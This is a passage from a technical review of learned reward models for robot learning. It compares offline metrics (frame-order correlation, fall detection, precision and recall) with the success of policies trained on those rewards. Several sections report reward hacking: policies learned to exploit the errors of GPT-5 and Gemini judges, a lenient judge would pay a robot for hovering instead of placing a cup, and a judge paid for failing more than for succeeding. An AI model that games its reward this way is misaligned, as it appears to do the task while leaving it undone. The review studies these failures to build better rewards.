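In the earlier version, RoboReward 8B beats Robometer, which could suggest that MAE predicts policy success and tau doesn't. The latest version reverses that ranking and could suggest the opposite. The earlier figures are consistent with a single round of 320 trials per policy, which would leave the difference between two policies uncertain by nearly 8 points either way, so RoboReward's 2.5-point lead meant very little. The latest figures deserve more weight because they rest on more trials, but Robometer's 4-point lead still comes from one training run per reward.

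Policies trained on different learned rewards also had little room to score differently. In the earlier version, a policy trained on the simulator's own reward reached 66.87%, only 10 points above the base policy.

### Imitation on a real robot

On a real robot arm, Wu and colleagues used the scores for imitation learning instead of PPO. In the earlier version, the arm tried 60 times to put a toy giraffe in a bowl, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the attempts that the completion model labeled successful. Successes rose from 23 to 31 out of 60 trials.

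A filter that is right 69% of the time can plausibly help this much. If 23 of the 60 attempts were successes and the filter was equally accurate on successes and failures, it would keep about 16 successes and 11 failures, raising the share of successes in the training data from 38% to 59%. But the experiment had no policy fine-tuned on all 60 attempts, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

The latest version adds results for plain Qwen3-VL, which vary widely by task. Imitation guided by its scores reached a 95.0% success rate on one task but cut success from 46.7% to 18.3% on another. Chance in the test trials is unlikely to explain a drop that large if there were about 60 trials, as in the giraffe experiment.

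No one could have predicted this from a single average score. A completion accuracy of 69%, for example, could be the average of 95% on one task and 43% on another, where the filter would do worse than chance. Imitation learning still produces a worse policy if the reward model selects the wrong recordings, even though it is supposed to tolerate the model's errors better than other uses do.

### The same model on two policies' rollouts

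Wu and colleagues also measured how well their reward models judged rollouts in ManiSkill3 itself, using the true outcomes from the simulator. They used the same frozen reward models to score rollouts from the base policy, then rollouts from the policy trained on the reward.

| Metric | Progress model, base policy | Progress model, trained policy | Completion model, base policy | Completion model, trained policy |
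|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.874 | 0.950 | 0.660 | 0.795 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 80.1% | 93.4% | 45.4% | 63.9% |
| Pearson correlation within an attempt | 0.577 | 0.671 | 0.257 | 0.331 |

The progress model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.874 to 0.950 without any change to the model. Only the behaviour was different.

The kinds of success and failure must differ to explain this, because a higher success rate alone doesn't change the expected ROC-AUC. Suppose a model scores a success above a near miss 70% of the time and above an obvious failure 98% of the time. Its ROC-AUC is 0.84 if half of the failures are near misses, and 0.95 if only a tenth are.

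Wu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the rewards are well aligned with true progress, and suggest that the trained policy moves in ways that are easier for the reward model to evaluate. That is plausible, because training favours attempts that score highly, and a clean success is the best way to score highly on a sound reward. But the analysis used 80 rollouts, and even if each policy contributed 80, the increase of 0.076 has an uncertainty of about ±0.09. All the metrics in the table moved in the same direction, but they come from the same rollouts, so they aren't independent evidence. For the frame-comparison model, the share of steps with the right direction rose only from 85.2% to 85.5%.

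The table can also be used to test whether ROC-AUC predicts policy performance. On the base policy's rollouts, the progress model scored 0.874 and the completion model 0.660, a far larger gap than most benchmarks show between neighbouring models. Yet the policies trained on them reached 58.94% and 57.00%, a difference too small to show which was better. In the earlier version, the completion model's policy did slightly better, with 60.93% against 60.00%.

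Robometer's results also vary with the recordings. Its Kendall's tau was 0.87 on an SO-101 arm and 0.48 on a pair of Koch arms, and RoboReward 4B's ranged from 0.33 to 0.70 across the same six scenes. These differences between scenes are much larger than the average gap of 0.14 between the two models.

An offline score therefore depends on both the reward model and the behaviours it is tested on. A ROC-AUC of 0.95 from one paper and 0.87 from another may describe equally good models, or even the same one. Scores are comparable only when the reward models are tested on the same rollouts. The most relevant rollouts are those of the policy that will be trained, though even these go out of date as the policy learns.

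## Frame-order scores: what they measure and what they miss

Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation between a model's progress scores and the order of the frames, computed only on videos in which the robot succeeds. Ma and colleagues introduced it to test Generative Value Learning (GVL) on more than 300 tasks and 20 types of robot, where training a policy for every task would have been impractical. Earlier papers had shown a few progress curves and left readers to judge whether they rose smoothly, whereas VOC quantifies this.

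### Why GVL shuffles the frames

When GVL received frames in their natural order, failed attempts had about the same VOC as successful ones. With shuffled frames, the VOC of failed attempts spread evenly over the whole range, which made the two groups distinguishable. Ma and colleagues leave the first frame in place because many robot videos would look just as plausible in reverse, so the model needs a marked starting point.

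VOC does not require the frames to be shuffled. Many later reward models, including Robometer, read them in order, and researchers still compare these models on VOC. A high VOC is weaker evidence for such a model because, without the safeguard of shuffling, elapsed time alone could produce it.

### VOC and the gains from weighted imitation

Ma and colleagues' evidence that VOC predicts policy performance comes from seven tasks on a two-armed robot. For each task, they trained one policy by ordinary imitation and another by imitation weighted with GVL's progress scores. They ran ten trials per policy, and the fractions in the results suggest that they gave partial credit for some trials.

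| Task | VOC | Ordinary imitation | Weighted imitation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| Fold dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Close laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Put bowl in rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Hand over pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 | −2.33 |
| Open drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Across the seven tasks, VOC and the change in successes have a Pearson correlation of 0.82, about as high as Lee and colleagues' 0.83. But without the gears and drawer tasks, the correlation is −0.05. Ma and colleagues explain that the overhead camera didn't show those two tasks in enough detail to distinguish progress. With ten trials per policy, none of the seven changes is large enough to rule out chance.

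The comparison is also between tasks, with the same reward model in every row. It supports checking VOC on a few demonstrations before weighting a dataset, because a value near zero suggests the model can't recognize what is happening. It doesn't show that a reward model with a VOC of 0.9 trains a better policy than one with a VOC of 0.8, although leaderboard readers use VOC to make that inference.

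Ma and colleagues also use GVL's VOC to grade recordings. In six simulated tasks, counting attempts as successful when their VOC was above 0.5 was correct 75% of the time when GVL had one example to learn from, and filtering attempts by VOC improved imitation learning at several thresholds. But one can't tell from a low VOC alone whether the attempt, the camera or the model is at fault. DROID, a large collection of household robot recordings, had an average VOC of −0.01, and many of its low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or blocked views.

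### A clock with a perfect score

A clock that scores only the share of the attempt that has elapsed gets a perfect VOC but is useless as a reward. On a 100-step recording, its score rises by 0.01 at every step. In weighted imitation with β = 5, every action therefore gets the same weight, exp(5 × 0.01), or about 1.05, and the result is ordinary imitation, with no gain on any task. In reinforcement learning that rewards the change in score, the robot receives 0.01 per step whether it carries the cup or drops it.

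VOC is also insensitive to how often a score changes. A score that rises through five equally spaced levels during an attempt, with equal time at each, has a Pearson correlation with time of √(1 − 1/25), or 0.98, even though it stays flat almost all of the time. Such a score gives the policy very little information about which of several hundred movements helped.

Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that in tasks like wiping or stirring, the frames have no unique order, so even a good reward model may get a low VOC.

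### Reversed playback and staged failures

A better test needs recordings in which time passes but progress doesn't increase. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 15 simulated and 20 real tasks that includes several such tests. The simplest, Cycle-VOC, plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and Cycle-VOC averages its correlation with the expected order in each half. The clock gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0.

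A model that judges only the current frame can do well on this test, but it can't track progress through repeated actions when the scene looks the same after each repetition. Memory-VOC applies the ordinary VOC formula to videos of such tasks. The clock again gets a perfect score on Memory-VOC, so both tests are needed.

Reversed playback is still artificial, because a falling cup looks different from reversed footage of someone lifting one. Robometer's training data also contained reversed clips, so it could have learned to recognise rewinding without learning to recognise accidents.

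Liu and colleagues therefore also recorded staged failures. An operator guides the robot into an error and then carries on, corrects the error, or tries to correct it and fails. The model's score should fall at the error and rise during a correction attempt. After that, it should keep rising if the correction worked and fall if it didn't. A model gets credit for a recording only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage.

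Among models without task-specific examples, GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest for tracking progress over time, at 89.97. It scored only 12.77 for failure and recovery, where the best model, Flora, scored 15.60. The strict marking partly explains these low scores, but the models also rank differently on the two measures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.86 for tracking progress, while LIV, an older model based on image-text similarity, scored 5.73. LIV scored higher for failure and recovery, at 4.49 compared with −2.17 for Claude Opus 5.5.

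### RRM-Bench-1K

In their survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues wanted failures that robots had produced by themselves, unlike those in RoboValue, which operators produced on purpose. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K (November 2026), contains 1,117 videos of trained policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. Annotators marked when the robot achieved or lost each part of a task, and fixed rules turned the marks into a task-state score that falls when the robot undoes its own progress.

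The benchmark uses four groups of videos, called contrast suites, to separate real progress from things that usually accompany it. In the first, the robot makes the right motion without the effect, for example by pressing a switch that doesn't flip. In the second, the robot violates the instruction, such as by putting a product in the wrong basket. The third covers achievements that may not last, as in one video where a robot shelves books and then knocks over the shelf. The fourth shows attempts from camera views that hide part of the evidence.

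Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including both specialised reward models and general vision-language models. At each one-second step in which the task state changed, they checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. Of the 17,381 changes, 1,702 were decreases. The table gives results for nine evaluators and the clock. Kendall's tau compares final scores with how complete each attempt was.

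| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's tau | Falls detected | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 23.7% | 0.354 |
| Flora 27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 47.2% | 0.252 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24.4% | 0.366 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26.3% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4.4% | 0.072 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 42.2% | 0.240 |
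| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 26.8% | 0.272 |
| RynnValue 4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 50.7% | 0.235 |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 0.081 | 50.3% | 0.182 |

The share of falls detected can mislead if false alarms aren't also counted. TOPReward detected half of the falls, but only 11% of the falls it predicted were real, barely more than the 9.8% expected from random guessing. Always answering "rising" would be correct for nine in ten changes, so F1 for falls is more informative than overall accuracy.

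The metrics rank the models differently. RynnValue has little more than half of RoboReward's VOC, but it ranks finished attempts better and detects over eleven times as many falls. VLAC-Cut has the highest F1 for falls of the 18 specialised models that use a single camera, but a lower VOC and tau than Robometer and RoboReward. Across those 18 models, VOC and F1 for falls have a Spearman correlation of 0.38, and in 52 of 153 pairs the model with the higher VOC has the lower F1. Unrelated metrics would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's VOC does give some information about how well it detects falls.

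With GVL's shuffled frames, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a VOC of 0.788 and detected 42% of falls. With frames in order and a different prompt, its VOC rose to 0.891 but it detected only 20% of falls, which fits the idea that order offers a shortcut. However, the model reported more falls with shuffled frames, and only 17% of those were real, compared with 69% with ordered frames. Its F1 was therefore higher with ordered frames, at 0.305 compared with 0.240.

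The labels also call for some caution. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt at part of a task, where the rules give temporary credit during the attempt and then remove it. A model that gives credit only after seeing a result would miss these falls, which is not obviously a mistake. Another 41% follow a drop or a failed release, which are clearer setbacks. Only 66 falls involve the loss of something the robot had already achieved, and they come from seven attempts. Robometer detected 55% of these 66 falls, and RoboReward detected none.

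### Judging the end and judging the middle

RoboReward was one of the best models at filtering finished attempts, despite its frame-order score of only 4.4%. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts with the highest final RoboReward scores, 93% were complete successes, compared with 47% for a random selection and 100% using Robometer's scores.

These results are compatible because filtering uses only the final score. To get a curve from RoboReward, Liang and colleagues had it grade longer and longer portions of each video. The grade stayed the same across 73% of the changes in task state. Like the staircase, the curve can rise with time fairly well on a successful video while missing most individual events.

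Although VLAC-Cut led on falls, it gave half of the failed attempts in the first two contrast suites a final score at least as high as the median for successful attempts at the same task, compared with 3% for Flora and 9% for Robometer. A model can detect a dropped object and still give a high final score to an attempt that ends with the object in the wrong basket.

A reward model may therefore judge finished attempts well without giving useful dense rewards, or the reverse. This may explain why RoboReward 8B worked well in Lee and colleagues' robot test, which used one grade per attempt, but not as a dense reward in ManiSkill3. If the grade barely changes when the arm drops an object, the reward does little to train the policy to stop dropping it.

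No experiment has tested this inference. RRM-Bench-1K used the 4B version of RoboReward, the ManiSkill3 result could be noise, and the two training setups differed in many other ways. A direct test would train the same policy twice with RoboReward 8B, once with a final grade and once with grades throughout the attempt.

### Similar VOC, different policies

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of two value models that VOC can't distinguish. Human demonstrations often contain mistakes that the operator then corrects. For their method, retry-supervised value learning (ReTVL), the team marked the start of each correction and trained a value model to score that moment lower than those before the mistake and after the recovery. They compared it with RECAP-Value, their version of an existing value model that learns from the number of steps left until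 success.

For both models, they used the same weighted imitation procedure on the same recordings, and ran 20 trials on each of four real tasks.

| Value model | VOC | Before the mistake scores above retry | After recovery scores above retry | Average policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary imitation) | – | – | – | 41.25% |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 | 62.5% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 | 80% |
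| TOPReward | 0.903 | 0.329 | 0.917 | not trained |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 | not trained |

A reward that only tracked elapsed time would fail the comparison before the mistake and pass the one after recovery, so the first column of retry scores is more informative. Consistent with the difference in scores, ReTVL's policy succeeded 14 more times in 80 trials than RECAP-Value's and did better on all four tasks. This may be because ReTVL gave bad actions an average weight of 0.11, while RECAP-Value gave them 0.54. Ordinary imitation gives every action a weight of 1.

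This is good evidence that value models with nearly equal VOC can still differ in ways that matter. It is weaker evidence that the retry score should replace VOC, because it compares only two value models and ReTVL is trained to do exactly what the retry score measures. Robometer would have been the ideal third case because it has the highest VOC of the four and the lowest retry score, but Qin and colleagues didn't train a policy with it. RECAP-Value's 21-point gain over ordinary imitation also shows that a value model can be useful even when it misses most mistakes.

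Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, tested a similar idea with reinforcement learning. They took one reward model trained on time labels and trained it further in several ways. One version got only more time labels. Another also learned from events in real attempts, such as a dropped cup, and had to score the state after the drop lower than the state before it. On four simulated tasks, with five runs each, the policy's success rate, averaged over its training, was 19.6% with time labels alone and 36.7% with the events added. Comparisons between whole attempts from the same extra recordings brought no improvement (19.4%).

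A third version learned only from the events. On held-out recordings of setbacks, it satisfied 58.9% of the expected relations, compared with 54.5% for the combined version and 41.6% for time labels alone. Yet it trained worse policies than the combined version on all four tasks. Its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, so they had almost no influence next to the reward for success. Like VOC, the test of expected relations checks only the direction of a change in score, so it could not detect that the changes were too small.

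Robometer's results in the same study were mixed. Used as a dense reward alongside the success signal, it reduced success on one group of simulated tasks from 66.4% to 56.4%. On real robots, it raised average success from 23.3% to 37.8% on three insertion tasks and from 66.7% to 81.7% on three others. Nie and colleagues had first adapted Robometer to each set of tasks, so these results are not for the released model. Still, they suggest that a model with Robometer's modest fall detection can provide a useful dense reward.

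### Frame order as the reward itself

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to put shuffled video frames in order, then freezes it. While the agent plays a game, the model ranks the agent's recent frames, usually 15, and the agent's only reward is the correlation between this ranking and the true order. An agent that moves the game towards its goal should produce frames that are easy to sort.

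The method works surprisingly well on Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game. The experiments also come close to testing the metric directly, because the team trained the ranking model on different videos and measured both its frame-order correlation on expert play and the success of the resulting agents.

| Training videos for the ranking model | Level 4 correlation | Level 4 success | Level 6 correlation | Level 6 success |
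|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0% | −0.07 | 4% |
| Other Game Boy games | 0.43 | 47% | 0.41 | 60% |
| A full playthrough of Catrap | 0.80 | 47% | 0.72 | 60% |

Policies failed on both levels when the reward's correlation was near zero. But the two trained models had the same average success, even though one's correlation was nearly twice the other's. With three runs per trained model and large differences between runs, a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed. The results fit the pattern in Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' robot study, where offline metrics identified the broken reward more clearly than they ranked the others.

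The weaknesses of frame order also appear when an agent optimises for it. On simulated robot tasks, Maksyuta and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave high scores to attempts that looked plausible but failed. They also scored a recording that ran forwards and backwards without net progress, and the reward kept accumulating when they used very short windows. This is probably because any smooth movement away from the first frame looks orderly over a few frames, even if it is in the wrong direction.

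### Which test fits which use

Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model must track the task more faithfully the harder a policy optimises against it. Their argument and Qin and colleagues' results suggest the following tests for each use of a reward model.

| Use of the score | What it has to get right | Offline test |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering finished attempts | The order of whole attempts | Kendall's tau, or the share of successes among the top-scoring attempts |
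| Weighting recorded actions | Which actions helped and which did harm | Scores before, during and after annotated retries |
| Monitoring a robot for failures | A prompt fall when something goes wrong | Fall detection and false alarms |
| Dense reward | Falls after setbacks, and no credit for wrong objects, wrong places or motion without effect | Fall detection and the contrast suites |

An end-of-episode reward requires more of the model than filtering but less than dense reward. It needs only a final judgment, but the policy can learn to produce attempts that the model misjudges. All of these uses also require a camera image that shows enough to judge the attempt, and none of the 27 evaluators could report that the decisive view was missing.

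VOC is still a quick first check, since a reward model that can't track progress in a clear, successful video of the task is unlikely to do so in a messy one. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting the clock's score alongside VOC, and falls separately.

The match in the table rests mostly on reasoning. RRM-Bench-1K and RoboValue score recordings and train no policies, so they show what VOC misses but not that fall detection predicts policy success better. The three outside reward models that Wu and colleagues used in ManiSkill3 allow a rough check. VOC and Kendall's tau in RRM-Bench-1K rank these models in the same order as the policies trained with them, while F1 for falls puts RoboReward last. This is very weak evidence against fall detection, because chance could explain the order of the RoboReward and TOPReward policies, which performed similarly, and the two studies used different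 sizes of RoboReward. But it also doesn't support the claim that fall detection is the better predictor for dense rewards.

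## False positives and false negatives: equal accuracy, unequal harm

The wrong-object and wrong-destination tests in RRM-Bench-1K check for false positives, where a reward model rewards behaviour that doesn't fulfil the task. A reward model can also produce false negatives, where it withholds reward from a success. Accuracy counts both errors equally, and so does MAE when the labels are just success and failure, but the two can affect a policy very differently.

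### Two judges with 96% accuracy

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed. Two success detectors classify the recordings, and each makes 40 errors. The strict detector misses 40 successes, while the lenient one accepts 40 failures.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Rewards given | 10 | 90 |
| Rewards for failures | 0 | 40 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.56 |
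| Recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |

(A judge that rejected every attempt would be 95% accurate, so 96% is not much of an achievement here.)

The strict judge looks like the better teacher because all its rewards are earned. Average reward suggests otherwise. If a share p of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share f of failures and misses a share m of successes, then

average reward = f + p(1 − f − m)

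If the policy succeeds at rate p, its average reward is 0.2p from the strict judge and 0.042 + 0.958p from the lenient judge. Raising success from 5% to 50% therefore adds only 0.09 to the average reward under the strict judge, but 0.43 under the lenient one. If errors fell on attempts at random, the lenient judge would reward improvement much more strongly.

Errors usually cluster, though. The lenient judge's 40 false rewards might all go to attempts in which the arm holds the cup just above the plate. A policy that always does this gets full reward without placing the cup, and hovering is probably easier to learn than placing. If the strict judge's misses cluster, for example on cups placed from the left, the policy can still learn to place them from the right.

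The number of attempts matters too. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses using a yes-or-no judge to pick one of N answers in language-model reasoning. False positives limit the success rate, while false negatives only slow the approach to that limit. When the choice among accepted attempts is random, the limit is the judge's precision. For the two judges here, with a random pick if no attempt is accepted, the chances of selecting a success are:

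| Attempts to choose from | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 18% | 43% |
| 100 | 65% | 56% |
| 400 | 98% | 56% |

The strict judge outperforms the lenient one only at 77 attempts or more. On a real robot, each attempt takes time and someone may have to reset the scene, so the lenient judge could easily be the better choice.

### Similarity rewards in three games

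In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether false positives harm learning more than false negatives. They used three games that give little reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the agent must collect keys and escape from rooms. In a Minigrid task, it must touch objects in the right order across nine rooms. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, it works towards mining a diamond.

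Written instructions guide the agent through each game, and a fine-tuned CLIP model adds reward when the agent's behaviour resembles the current instruction. Pixl2R uses only the latest frame, while ELLM- uses a series of recent frames. The baseline for both, DEIR, rewards the agent for seeing new things and ignores the instructions. All agents learned with PPO, and their scores combine the success rates on all the subtasks.

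| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

On average across the games, agents with similarity rewards did 41% to 49% worse than agents rewarded for exploration. They also did worse than agents with no added reward, although the difference in Montezuma was tiny.

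To test the CLIP models for false positives, the team altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions. They played recordings backwards, changed "do" to "do not", swapped the order of two joined tasks, or cut one of them out. The recordings no longer fulfilled their instructions, but the scores stayed high, even though the models had been trained on similar altered pairs as counterexamples. While learning, agents in Montezuma received rewards even for falling off cliffs.

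Huang and colleagues also argue that good offline precision didn't help. They cite Pixl2R's model, which had a reported precision of 0.98 on Crafter, where the agent still did badly. That precision is doubtful because the same table lists a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.76. If precision and recall were both 0.98, F1 would be 0.98 too. A precision of 0.62 would fit the other two figures.

The comparison with DEIR can't isolate the effect of false positives either, since the models also missed many successes in Minigrid.

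### Exact rewards, corrupted on purpose

For a cleaner test, Huang and colleagues computed exact rewards from the game's internal state and then added errors. One version removed the reward from x% of the rewarded states. The other kept all the rewards and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false rewards reduced the agents' final scores more than the missing rewards did.

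But the same x can produce different amounts of error in the two versions. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 each. At 10%, the first version removes one reward worth 1, while the second adds 100 false rewards worth 10 in total. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) made a fairer comparison by holding the total amount of error equal, using language models that reward their own answers. Excess reward still did much more harm than missing reward. Errors that depended on the model's own behaviour also did more harm than independent ones, which fits the point about clustering.

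A further experiment in Montezuma's Revenge combined exact and corrupted rewards with another exploration bonus, RND.

| Rewards added to the game's own | Agents that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Exact instruction rewards | 100% |
| Exploration | 100% |
| Exploration and exact instruction rewards | 100% |
| Exploration, and instruction rewards that also pay near the target | 73.3% |
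| Exploration, and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% |

When rewards did not depend on the order of the instructions, agents kept heading for the exit door without the key. The false rewards caused this harm without changing the best policy, since completing every instruction would still have earned the most reward.

Huang and colleagues treat exploration alone as a reward model that misses every success. All the agents trained this way reached the goal, so the paper concludes that false negatives are less harmful than false positives. But the setup in the first row can also be treated as a reward model that misses every success, and none of its agents reached the goal. Missing rewards were harmless only because agents could solve the task with the exploration bonus alone.

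### The argument from performance bounds

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on earlier work on heuristics in reinforcement learning. They treat the reward model's score as an estimate h(s) of the future reward available from state s. The true value under the best policy is V(s). Adding h to the reward creates a modified problem, in which the best achievable value is W(s). The agent's shortfall then has two parts: regret, from not finding the best policy for the modified problem, and bias, from solving the modified problem instead of the real one. The bias is at most

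(1 − λ)γ(A + B)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the influence of h as it rises. A and B are expected sums over time:

A = Σ (λγ)^(t−1) × (V(sₜ) − h(sₜ)), along the best policy's path

B = Σ γ^(t−1) × (h(sₜ) − W(sₜ)), along the agent's own path

Underestimates increase A, but only up to its value when h is zero everywhere. Overestimates increase B, and the damage can compound because overrated states attract the agent, which then visits more of them. If h is "pessimistic", B is never positive, so A alone limits the bias. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bound holds under false negatives but not under false positives.

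This explains well why false positives can be so harmful, but it doesn't prove that false negatives are safe. The definition of pessimism requires that for every state, some action gives r + γh(s′) of at least h(s), where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. A missed success can violate this too. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, which leads to a final reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The true values are 0.9 and 1. If the model rates state 1 correctly but gives state 2 a zero, looking one step ahead from state 1 gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. This is less than 0.9, so the condition fails even though the model overestimates neither state.

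The argument also assumes that particular game states show whether an instruction has been fulfilled, which is a strong assumption for a model that judges a stretch of behaviour. It also treats regret as a matter for the learning algorithm. But missed successes probably do most of their harm by increasing regret, because an agent that rarely receives a reward has trouble finding a good policy at all.

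### A reward that pays once

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity score with

reward = max(1 − q, 0) if the score passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise

where q is the share of recent time steps at which the model judged that instruction fulfilled. An instruction that seems fulfilled 30% of the time pays 0.7. It also pays only once, whereas the original methods kept paying until an instruction had earned 2.0. The team set the threshold using correct pairs, with the aim that at least 90% of them would pass. This limits missed successes, but it doesn't guarantee a low rate of false positives.

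| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With a one-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With the frequency discount as well | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| With both and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The gains in Minigrid are large, but in Crafter the full method scored 15% below plain Pixl2R, and the ELLM- version lost about 12%. Crafter agents have to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the discount penalises rewards that recur often. Even with DEIR added, the Crafter agents scored well below the 16.8 of agents with no added reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed list of instructions, which doesn't cover situations such as a zombie attack. False positives may therefore not explain all of the similarity rewards' poor performance in Crafter.

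They also acknowledge that their tasks were deliberately long, with extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the effect of false positives. In other settings, rewarding a partly correct attempt may help the agent explore.

### Over-rewarding after CLIP

Newer reward models still score flawed attempts too highly. Tian and colleagues compared the scores from ReWiND, GVL (with GPT-5) and Robo-Dopamine against human rankings of robot attempts. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% on tool use. Guessing would get 50%. In one recording, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models kept raising their scores.

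The evidence that over-rewarding is the main problem comes mostly from individual recordings like the one with the lid. The pairwise results can't show this, because a model also gets a pair wrong when it scores the better attempt too low. Giving GVL written descriptions of failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failure improved it by about 10% even on the hardest ones. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks. The team also did not train a policy with the improved rewards.

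Demo2Reward, the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, does test the effect on policies. It leaves the judge, Qwen3-VL 8B, unchanged and rewrites the instruction given to it. A second model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps those that do better on clips from 3 to 10 successful demonstrations. The objective is

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted

so avoiding false positives counts 100 times as much as recognising successes. A judge that rejects everything already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search can get stuck there, so the team runs it ten times and keeps the best result.

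| Simulated task | Failures accepted, before and after | Successes accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Can into a container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Ring-shaped nut onto a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Square nut onto a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

Policies trained with the new instruction did better on all four tasks. On the ring-shaped nut, the original judge accepted failures almost nine times as often as successes, so a policy could have raised its average reward by failing more.

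The square nut is the most striking case. The new instruction cut the false-positive rate from just 1.4% to zero and lost four-fifths of the recognised successes, yet the policy improved. By the formula for average reward, the incentive to succeed should have weakened, because 1 − f − m fell from 0.32 to 0.07.

However, the clips may overstate how many successes the judge missed in training. They came from demonstrations cut off at every time step, so some end just as the nut reaches the peg, but under the new instruction, an attempt succeeds only once the gripper has let go. During policy training, the judge saw each attempt only at its end, when the gripper had had more time to release the nut. The "failures" were unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, so the judge may still have rewarded failures during training despite its 0% false positive rate on the clips.

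On a real robot that puts a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as an exact reward over three training runs, and its success rate was about 20% higher than the original instruction's after about 100 attempts. RoboReward 8B ranks first on RoboRewardBench, but in simulation its grades did not train a consistently successful policy in any of the three ways the team tried converting them.

### When strictness is cheap

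In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the reward model stricter by raising its threshold for accepting an attempt. They fine-tuned a video model to predict the results of a robot's actions, used it to generate 500 imagined attempts per task, and trained the policy on those the reward model accepted. On 40 attempts with human labels, the reward model's plain yes-or-no answer accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures. Filtering this way would raise the share of successes in the training data only from 55% to 65%. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false positives.

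Missed successes do little harm here because the video model can always generate more attempts. After two rounds, the policy succeeded in 86.8% of trials on average, compared with 46.0% at the start and 75.2% when imitating only real successes. Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy without the stricter threshold, so we don't know how much the threshold contributed to the gain.

A strict reward can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* shows that a policy can stall for an arbitrarily long time on mediocre outputs that earn a moderate reward, so scoring those outputs too low can help the policy reach better ones.

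### When missed successes stall learning

The box-pulling task shows the opposite danger, false negatives. Before Demo2Reward changed the instruction, the judge detected none of the successes in the clips. It made no false positives, but a policy can't learn from a reward that is always zero.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found a less extreme version of this problem in *SOLE-R1*. They trained robots from random starting policies on 40 tasks, using only a model's progress scores as reward. Policies trained with their own model, also called SOLE-R1, reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. To analyse the failures, they compared the progress each model predicted with what the robot had achieved. With GPT-5 and Gemini, predicted progress was mostly high and true success low, because the policies had learned to exploit the models' errors. With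 SOLE-R1, both were more often low. The model usually detected that the robot hadn't succeeded, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

Two changes to SOLE-R1 shifted the balance between these problems. Training it only on expert recordings increased over-rewarding. Removing its written reasoning made the scores flatter, so they barely changed after small but important steps.

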